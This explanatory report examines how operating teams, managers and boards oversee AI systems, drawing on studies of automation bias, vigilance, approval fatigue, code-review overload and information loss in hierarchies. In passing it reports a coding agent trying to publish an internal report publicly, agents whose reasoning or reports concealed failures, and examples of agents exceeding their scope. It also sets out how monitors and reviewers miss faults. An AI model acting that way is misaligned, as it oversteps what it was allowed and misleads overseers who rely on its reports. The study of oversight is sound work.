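# Human-in-the-loop and higher-level oversight of AI: what operating teams, managers and boards can see and correct

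## What does it mean to be in the loop, and why are boards called too distant?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. In most organisations, several groups share this work. Some see individual outputs as they appear. Others, especially board directors, know the system mainly through reports, although they have the authority to withdraw it. Laws and guidelines often ask for a "human in the loop", a phrase that describes a technician at a screen much better than a director.

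An overseer is a person or body whose task is to monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that oversight is deliberate, so an organisation has to assign the task to somebody, train them and give them a place in its structure. They measure the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. This measure applies to both technicians and boards, so it can be used to compare them.

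### One system and the people above it

One example from Gaube and colleagues is a hospital tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. It can miss a bleed, delay a diagnosis or prompt unnecessary treatment. Suppose a hospital company runs this tool.

The radiologists and emergency clinicians who read the tool's flags are the operating team, the people who run, test or use an AI system day to day and can act on it directly. The risk and safety staff are a senior radiologist, who audits the team's decisions, and clinical safety officers, who watch for drift (a gradual change in how well the tool performs). A radiology governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients.

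The published example ends with that committee, but a company has more levels above it. Executives decide what to buy and how many radiologists to employ. The board of directors supervises the executives, often through a smaller committee for risk or safety. Outside the company are the vendor, who can retrain the tool, and auditors and regulators. A company that builds AI models has much the same levels, with engineers and testers in place of the radiologists. Higher-level oversight is oversight by executives, a board or a board committee, who know the system mainly through reports.

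In 1997, long before AI tools reached hospitals, Jens Rasmussen proposed a framework of six layers for analysing accidents: the work itself at the bottom, then staff, management, the company, regulators and associations, and government. Gaube and colleagues place AI oversight in a similar scheme because, they argue, human oversight cannot deal with every risk and must be part of a larger system of risk management. The board belongs to the company layer, so regulators, associations and government oversee it.

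### In, on and over the loop

People are in the loop when each of a system's actions or outputs goes through them, so they can approve, change or stop it. They are on the loop when they watch a system that acts by itself and can step in. They are over the loop when they set the system's purposes and limits and review its overall performance, but leave its individual actions to others.

The idea of a person over the loop comes from European policy, where it is called "human-in-command". The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, used the term in 2017. Catelijne Muller, who was responsible for the committee's opinion, explained in the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* that she meant more than technical control, and that people should also command "if, when and how AI is used". The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI set human-in-command beside the other two approaches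 in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, defined all three in a footnote. It describes human-in-command as the capability "to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. This can include deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, or setting how much discretion the people working with it have.

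These are the kind of decisions that executives and boards make and that a radiologist on a night shift usually cannot, though the definition does not mention boards. The Commission conceded in the footnote that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. Where people can exercise less oversight, it asked for more testing and stricter governance.

People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to define the terms more precisely by what a person causes, regardless of where the person stands. A person is in the loop if the system can't produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the system runs by default but they can stop or redirect it. An older scale of automation shows the difference. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves.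 At level six, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, so it goes ahead if they say nothing.

On this account, a person is in the loop if the output cannot take effect without their sign-off, however little thought they give it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, add that a person who routinely approves everything provides no oversight. So a person can be in the loop without overseeing the system. A radiologist who clicks through every flag is closer to the tool than any director, but may be no better at overseeing it.

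Baum and Laux also divide on-the-loop oversight by its timing. A synchronous overseer watches in real time and can intervene before an output takes effect. An asynchronous overseer reads logs or audits at intervals, and any correction applies to later outputs. An anticipatory overseer sets constraints and permissions before the system runs. Only the synchronous overseer can change a particular decision. The anticipatory overseer, who comes closest to being over the loop, must instead judge whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough. For example, an automated car makes an emergency stop too fast for anyone to intervene, but somebody can still adjust how sensitive the brake is.

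AI agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools, with little or no human input between steps. Baum and Laux expect that agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to react, while limits set in advance could still work. If they are right, being over the loop becomes more important as systems become more autonomous.

However, Baum and Laux count setting limits as oversight only if the person setting them can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits accordingly. A choice that nobody can revisit is design. A board that approves an AI policy but cannot learn how the system then performs comes close to making such a choice. It has helped shape how the system is used, but it is hard to say that the board oversees the system.

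### The loop is a control loop

The "loop" in all these phrases is the control loop of engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight in the same form. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides what to do (possibly nothing) and intervenes. The intervention changes the system or the way people use it, and the overseer goes back to monitoring. In the hospital the steps look like this:

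| Step | At the scan | Further up |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The radiologist notices false positives and false negatives | Dashboards summarise trends for the clinical safety officers |
| Assess the risk | The radiologist judges that a wrong output endangers the patient | A clinical safety officer reviews emerging patterns, such as over- or under-treatment |
| Decide | The radiologist chooses to override the tool | The governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups |
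| Intervene | The radiologist changes the report | The clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor |

The steps are the same in both columns, but the radiologist applies them to one scan, and the correction affects that patient. The safety officer applies them to a pattern that becomes visible only after many scans, so the correction affects later patients.

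Gaube and colleagues sort oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight means halting, changing or overriding single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects a report. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases and changing the system or the work around it, as when a developer detects drift and retrains the model. Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining. Overseers who meet a risk they cannot deal with can escalate it, which means passing it to a layer with more authority. The framework has no separate layer for a board. A board would draw on these layers indirectly, and mostly on systemic and compliance oversight.

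The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. The radiologist is both a user of the tool and its real-time overseer, and so is partly checking work that he or she helped to produce. Baum and Laux regard such double roles as a design problem.

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar view from operations management. Drawing on control theory and interviews with managers, he describes oversight as recursive, with loops nested inside other loops in an organisation. The safety officer oversees how radiologists and the tool work together, the executives oversee the safety officer's arrangements, and the board oversees the executives. He also separates the function of oversight from the choice of who performs it, which comes later and depends on whether a person, a committee or another program would do it better.

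Oversight is a loop only if the overseer's correction reaches the system and the overseer learns the result. Over three months, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant used by 159 students in a university statistics course. The tutors read conversation logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of this feedback before exposing students to changes based on it, so it went into the model only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered, even after the researchers improved the interface. The group was small, and the researchers claim no generality. But the tutors could read the raw conversations, so lack of access to the system's outputs cannot explain their uncertainty. Directors who ask for a change and never hear whether anyone made it would be in a similar position.

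### What an overseer needs

In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, monitoring first requires that relevant information be available to the overseer, through sources such as logs, alerts, confidence estimates and comparisons with outside benchmarks. This information is less useful when it is delayed or scattered across several systems. The overseer must then detect the signal in it, which is harder with a poor interface or waning attention. Finally, the overseer must interpret the signal correctly, which depends on experience, training and a clear standard for what counts as a problem. A person can fail at any of these steps. For example, a safety officer may have a chart showing that the tool is missing more bleeds but not look at it, or may look at it and attribute the increase to a difficult month.

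Intervention also requires capability and feasibility. To be capable, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness to act, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Intervention is feasible if a suitable action exists and its cost, effort and risk are bearable. Between the radiologist and the board, only the radiologist can correct tonight's report and only the board can withdraw the tool, which would rarely be sensible over one bad scan. Gaps can remain even when authority is clearly assigned. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffused between two people whom the organisation had formally named as overseers.

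Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, whose work Gaube and colleagues build on, ask what must be true of the individual overseer. They take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk and derive four conditions from it:

- Causal power: some action of the overseer can actually avert the risk.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the risk, and about which action would reduce it.
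- Self-control: the overseer can choose that action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together suffice for moral responsibility, so they equate an overseer's effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If a company names someone as overseer but withholds the information or the power to act, that person is neither effective nor, on this theory, morally responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same arrangement, in which people are held responsible without the means to prevent harm while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

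A board has a great deal of causal power on paper, but Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which others ignore the overseer's actions by default. A board resolution that nobody carries out would be one of these. Self-control is probably a smaller problem for directors than for the operating team. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who watches a fleet of automated vehicles, a job so uneventful that the mind wanders. Having too many outputs to review can also wear down attention. Intentions can go wrong at any level. Executives may want a product out by a certain date, and Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

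A board looks weakest on epistemic access, but Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the overseer's objective, not complete knowledge. A director deciding whether the hospital should keep the tool needs different knowledge from a radiologist correcting a scan, and may well need less, though it still has to be accurate.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law turns some of these conditions into a duty. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds in its summary that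 they should be able to disregard an output, override it, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Baum and Laux class this as a demanding form of on-the-loop oversight because the person must be prepared, able and in a position to intervene. The requirements fit a radiologist or a safety officer much better than a director, whose legal duties come from company law.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a European leasing industry association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems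 include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, and the products include medical devices. The hospital's CT tool would probably fall under the later date.

### Why boards look distant

Doubts about boards as monitors predate the current interest in AI. In *The Board Monitoring Function*, Kourabas and Tsang (2025) describe three constraints that corporate governance scholars have thought hamper the boards of large public companies: time, information and composition. Directors typically serve part-time and meet at intervals. They get much of their information about the company from the managers they are supposed to monitor. A board may also have no member who can judge the matter in front of it.

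With an AI system, these constraints correspond to the three parts of distance, which is how far an overseer is from the system in information, time and expertise. The information constraint corresponds directly, since a director sees a summary of the CT tool's results while the radiologist sees the scan. Shortage of time corresponds more loosely to oversight latency, the time from a system's first faulty action to an effective correction. A director with many free hours would still act late if the report arrived late, but a board that deals with AI only at scheduled meetings adds its own waiting time to every other delay. Composition corresponds only partly to expertise, because it also covers the members' independence from management.

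The older doubts were about whether boards could monitor managers. An AI system adds at least one more link to the chain, because the board now depends on managers, who depend on staff, who depend on what the tool shows them. This strengthens the case that boards are too distant.

One reply is that this complaint judges directors by the operating team's job. Directors don't need to check individual CT scans. A board over the loop has to know how the tool performs overall, learn of serious changes early enough to revise the limits, and include or consult people who understand what the figures mean. Information, latency and expertise still matter, but the board's requirements for each are different. The remaining disagreement is about whether boards get even that much, which is a factual question whose answer will vary between companies.

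Kourabas and Tsang think that AI might itself ease the constraints on boards by helping them work more efficiently. Using Australian law as their example, they add that some of these efficiencies may conflict with established accountability rules, and that individual directors remain responsible for the board's decisions. They therefore call for the "right-human-in-the-loop", meaning that companies should involve suitable people in overseeing decisions that use AI. Suitability is a higher standard than closeness to the system, and the operating team has to meet it too.

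## What can the operating team see and correct, and where does it fail?

The operating team works with the system's raw record, which few people above the team open. For an AI agent, this record includes the instructions it received, the commands it ran, the files and web pages it opened, and the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Researchers call the part that a person reads a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. The trace shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots linked to the actions they belong to. The user can also watch the browser live.

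An engineer can use the trace to find out what an agent was attempting when it failed. The team also learns what is normal, though people seldom write this knowledge down. A radiologist who uses the CT tool every night may know that it flags too many scans from one machine, and an engineer may know that an agent rarely needs more than a few minutes for a certain job.

The team can usually also act on the system directly. Rejecting an output is least disruptive, because nobody has used it yet. Stopping a run prevents further actions but leaves earlier ones in place, possibly half finished. Revoking access, such as to a database, limits what the system can do next, even if the team doesn't yet understand the fault. Rolling back returns files or software to an earlier version but does not undo effects elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists such effects as a separate problem,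 called external impact.

An incident described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows why the timing of a correction matters. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, an AI developer, the company's coding agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. If the report had been published, the team could have deleted the page but not copies other people had made.

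The record can also mislead the people who read it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run tasks with Magentic-UI. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to research in which an agent's written reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions, and to agents whose reports concealed failures. Unlike a distant overseer, the team can check the log against the cart, but this helps only if it does so.

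### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues restate it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on. The cases that still need a person are rare and difficult, so operators have to step in where they have had the least practice.

According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, automation turns active controllers into passive supervisors of systems that very rarely fail. When such a system does fail, they may have trouble understanding the cause and choosing the right action. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Being out of the loop here means no longer following what the system does, and even someone who signs every output can be in that position.

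Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, when a person takes over from a failing system, from error detection, when a person notices that an output is wrong. Bainbridge's irony is clearest in handover. With AI tools, error detection is often harder, because a wrong answer can look as finished as a right one.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because extended use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research rather than new experiments. It combines several effects, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

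### Automation bias and vigilance

The evidence for automation bias includes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on radiologists much like those in the hospital example. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

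Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions also cut the accuracy of moderately experienced readers, from 81.3% to 24.8%, while very experienced ones dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. All the readers could see the images, so lack of access to the evidence can't explain the errors.

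The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI product did not exist. A tool that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would also be a poor one. Radiologists using a better tool would see fewer wrong suggestions but might be less prepared for them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy below the level people reached without help.

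Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In laboratory studies from 1948 onwards, Mackworth found that people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review later explanations in *The vigilance decrement*. Watchers may become worse at telling a target from the background, demand more evidence before reporting one, or both. A break might restore a tired reviewer's ability to distinguish faults, while a reviewer who has stopped expecting faults may need evidence that they still occur.

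A slow change is harder to notice than a single target. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians made diagnoses with an AI system that became less reliable from one block of cases to the next. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system. The physicians' trust and confidence did fall somewhat during the experiment, so they may have reacted to the errors without recognising a trend.

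Half of the physicians recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the system's, as is often recommended to keep human judgement independent. They were no better than the others at noticing the decline, though with 24 people in each group a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The result also weakens the claim that the operating team knows what is normal. The physicians met the errors one case at a time, whereas a chart of accuracy by block would have made them easy to see.

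Dull work makes attention harder to sustain. The tutors Faas and colleagues followed disliked how repetitive it was to review chat logs. They found the task more stimulating when a filter let them choose which conversations to focus on.

### People supervising agents

Coding agents are convenient for studying oversight because researchers can plant a defect and see who finds it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. An agent wrote the code, and the participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it over. The researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee the code was right.

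In two of the six tasks, the code contained a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. If a manager had asked these participants whether they had reviewed the code properly, their sincere answers would have been misleading.

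The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the silent defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. This suggests that counting clicks is a poor way to measure oversight, but it does not prove that more time would have led participants to the defect, since finding and fixing one also takes time.

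Two other tasks contained a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants readily identified these defects, and the warning may have briefly made them more careful. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, the alertness that follows an incident fades quickly once the system works again.

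Skill also mattered. The success rate with silent defects was 16.7% among beginners, 39.1% among intermediate programmers and 57.1% among advanced ones. People who stop programming because an agent does it for them may therefore lose the skill they need to catch the agent's mistakes. In an earlier interview study by the same researchers, one participant said their coding skills were "getting rusty".

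Direct evidence of such skill loss is more limited than the evidence for automation bias. Dissanayake and colleagues compared different people at one time, so they did not measure whether anyone's skills declined. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of skill loss in several fields, along with initial evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. But writing essays is quite different from supervising an agent, and a change in brain connectivity does not show that a person would miss errors.

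People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. The experiment gives some support to both views. People who often used agents were no better at catching silent defects than people who rarely did, so experience alone does not seem to be enough. But the success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after the researchers had shown participants how their earlier solutions performed. Practice and feedback may each account for some of the gain.

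Better displays are another possible remedy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that Magentic-UI's users considered its traces wordy and repetitive, and missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A short summary makes the process easy to see but can hide a mistake in one of its steps, and the mistake is hard to find in a full trace because there is so much text.

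### Approval by habit

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, which puts the user in the loop in the strict sense. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review them, because most commands are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may find it easier to judge whether a plan describes the work they want than whether a line of shell code is safe.

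Many users also choose to see fewer permission requests. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that allow certain shell commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

Anthropic tested the habit with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor paid to take part in a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

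Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and may have been less careful because nothing of theirs was at risk. But that does not readily explain why they got worse as the session went on, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Even the early rate of 17% was very low, and the fall to 5% is the best evidence here that repeated requests themselves wear down scrutiny.

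The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which is sensible if review requests become rare enough for people to read them. Users already seem to be reviewing more selectively. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study, based on millions of interactions, in which experienced users moved from being "in the loop" to "on the loop": they approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing items one by one when the work affects other teams.

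Mitchell and colleagues warn that habitual approval could also distort training. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate their systems. If a tired user approves a fluent explanation without checking it, and the developer counts this approval as a success, training may favour explanations that are easy to approve, which would make the system's errors harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk and don't claim to have measured it in a deployed agent.

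### More work than reviewers can read

A careful reviewer can still have too much to review. In software companies, a developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this goal in the tenth month.

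Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. About half continued to receive an approval without comment. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company measured its success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not reflect any of these changes.

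He and colleagues found no collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. After adjustment for author, month and size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than others, so reviewers were still engaging with them. But these measures cover a short period and would miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new code repositories, which makes it an unusually favourable case. It remains unclear whether the company lost useful oversight or dropped unnecessary checks.

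Public software projects show a similar pattern among people who run many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organisations that do AI research and development in public. Another person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, much as in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. For people running fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. The same kind of contributor already had a lower rate in early 2024, about 50%, so agents cannot account for the whole gap between the two groups.

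Some companies have also handed code review to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. Developers in the study thought AI reviewers improved quality and speed, but those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

Reviewers can quickly fall behind, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 50 actions an hour, for a total of 50,000. If ten reviewers each check 120 actions an hour, or one every 30 seconds, together they check 1,200, which is 2.4% of the total.

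Now suppose that 20 of the 50,000 actions belong to one fault. If the reviewers choose actions at random, each faulty action has a 97.6% chance of escaping them. The probability that at least one of the 20 appears in the sample is:

1 − 0.976²⁰ ≈ 0.38

The reviewers would have about a 38% chance of looking at any part of the fault. If they recognised only half of the faulty actions they looked at, their chance of catching the fault would fall to about 21%. If they recognised only 13.6%, the success rate of Anthropic's testers, their chance would be about 6%.

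Random sampling works much better for common faults than for rare ones. A fault that produced 200 actions in the hour would appear in the sample more than 99% of the time, while a single disastrous action would appear 2.4% of the time. The company would need 46 reviewers to have a 90% chance of looking at at least one of the 20 actions, and 417 to read everything. It could do better by directing reviewers to risky actions, such as deletions or payments, but someone would have to foresee which actions are risky.

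Most deployed agents have had much shorter runs than this example implies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The paper also shows that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy without human help, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

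### What more reviewers would not change

Adding reviewers would not necessarily reveal more of the pattern. With 46 reviewers in the example, the sample would contain about two of the 20 faulty actions on average, and different reviewers would probably see them. If each action looked harmless by itself, both reviewers might approve. A team also sees mainly its own system, so radiologists in one hospital cannot tell from their own scans whether the same CT tool is missing bleeds elsewhere.

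Supervising an agent closely can narrow a person's view further. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on web pages designed to manipulate users, for example with unfavourable default settings. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But they also concentrated on the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. A second supervisor following the same agent would probably concentrate on the same path.

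Deadlines reduce scrutiny even when more people share the work. In the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants said that under time pressure they cared more about finishing than about how the AI had produced its output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the executive's target rewarded merged changes and set no level for review. Extra reviewers with the same target would have had the same reason to approve quickly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets for overseers and separating overseers from people who benefit when an output passes. Both changes usually need a manager's authority, so the team can only request them.

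People also get used to a system, especially one that has worked well. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 people took repeated drives in a partially automated car that performed reliably. Their trust rose a little in the early sessions and then levelled off. When the system failed at the end of the last drive, 19 intervened only after passing a speed limit sign too fast, and two hit an obstacle. The failure may have been hard for anyone to handle, so habit may not explain every late reaction.

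Odd behaviour can become familiar in the same way if nothing bad follows it. An engineer who sees an agent retry a forbidden command may investigate the first time and ignore it the twentieth. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* measures drift against an explicit reference, such as a goal or a policy. A team that only compares this week's behaviour with last week's has no fixed reference and can miss a series of small changes. New reviewers would not solve this if they learned what was normal from colleagues who had already adjusted to the changes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether people still catch them. If the whole team has come to accept a behaviour, someone outside the team would have to set the test, because nobody inside would still recognise the behaviour as an error.

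## What is lost as information travels up to the board?

Anyone checking an operating team from outside has to start with what the team and its managers pass on. Several people have usually worked on a quarterly report or dashboard before it reaches the directors. Some information is lost when figures are summarised, some because judgement is hard to write down, and some because the people who write the reports care how they turn out. A report can also describe a system accurately even though the company no longer uses it in the way the board approved.

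### Twenty breaches in a million runs

No board could read the record of every run, so somebody has to aggregate, which means combining many observations into one figure. The summary is sometimes more useful than the raw material, as a chart would have been for the physicians who missed their AI system's decline. But an average hides rare and serious events.

Suppose a company's AI agents complete 1,000,000 runs in a quarter. In 20 of them, an agent seriously breaches its scope, meaning the systems and actions the company has authorised. One agent deletes a customer's database, for example, and another uses a password it found in a file. The share of runs without a serious breach is:

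1 − 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.99998

The dashboard shows "99.998% within scope", which is correct. If its designer rounds to one decimal place, it shows 100.0%.

A director can't reconstruct the events from this figure. They may be 20 unrelated accidents or one fault that occurred 20 times. They may also all come from 400 runs in which an agent had access to a payment system, which would mean that agents breached their scope in 5% of the runs where a breach mattered most.

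The percentage can also improve while the harm grows. If the company doubles its runs to 2,000,000 and breaches rise from 20 to 30, the percentage rises from 99.998% to 99.9985%. The original 20 also include only the breaches that somebody noticed. If the company's monitoring caught half of them, there were 40, and better monitoring would make the dashboard look worse without any change in the agents.

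The company could avoid most of this by giving the board a list of the serious breaches alongside the percentage. Twenty events, with a few lines on each, would fit on two pages. But somebody has to recognise each event as serious and report it, and the people who pass the report up to the board can shorten it, soften it or leave it out.

### Losses multiply from level to level

Economists have a simple model of what happens to a message in a hierarchy. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, wanted to explain why firms do not grow without limit, so he followed instructions down the hierarchy. In his model, every manager directs the same number of subordinates, and only a fraction of a manager's intent survives each step down. If that fraction is α and the firm has n levels, the share of the top's intent that reaches the workers at the bottom is:

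αⁿ⁻¹

With five levels, there are four handoffs. If each preserves 90% of what was received (α = 0.9), about 66% (0.9⁴) of what the people at the top wanted reaches the bottom.

This limits the size of the firm. An extra level lets it employ many more workers, but each does 10% less of what the people at the top want than before, and wages do not fall to match. After enough levels, another worker costs more than they contribute.

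The same arithmetic applies to warnings on their way up. Suppose an engineer notices that an agent has started searching for passwords. She tells her team lead, who tells the head of safety, who tells the chief executive, who tells the board. If each of these four handovers succeeds with probability 0.8, the probability that the warning reaches the board is:

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

If a warning must go through four handovers to reach the board, and each person passes on 80% of warnings, the board hears about 41% of them. For the board to hear 90%, each handover would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time. Warnings can also stop well below the board. For example, an observation made at OpenAI in late May 2026 did not reach the company's incident leaders.

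The 41% figure assumes that every handover has the same, independent chance of success. It also assumes that the warning has one route and one attempt, and arrives either whole or not at all. Real companies break all of these assumptions, in some ways that raise the figure and others that lower it.

Independence is perhaps the least realistic assumption. Suppose 80% of warnings include a figure and everyone passes them on, while the other 20% are hunches that nobody passes on. The first handover still succeeds 80% of the time, but every warning that gets through it also gets through the rest, so the board hears of 80% of warnings and none of the hunches. On the other hand, a warning may seem less urgent to people further from the system, making them less likely to pass it on. If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, only about 30% of warnings reach the board.

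Extra routes to the board help if they are independent. Two such routes of four handovers each would raise the chance that the board hears of a problem from 41% to 65%. But if every route ends with the same chief executive, that chance cannot exceed 80%, however many routes there are. A direct reporting channel from the engineer to the board would leave only one handover. Repeated warnings also help. If the fault recurs and sets off five separate warnings, the chance that at least one reaches the board is 93%, provided people treat the fifth as seriously as the first.

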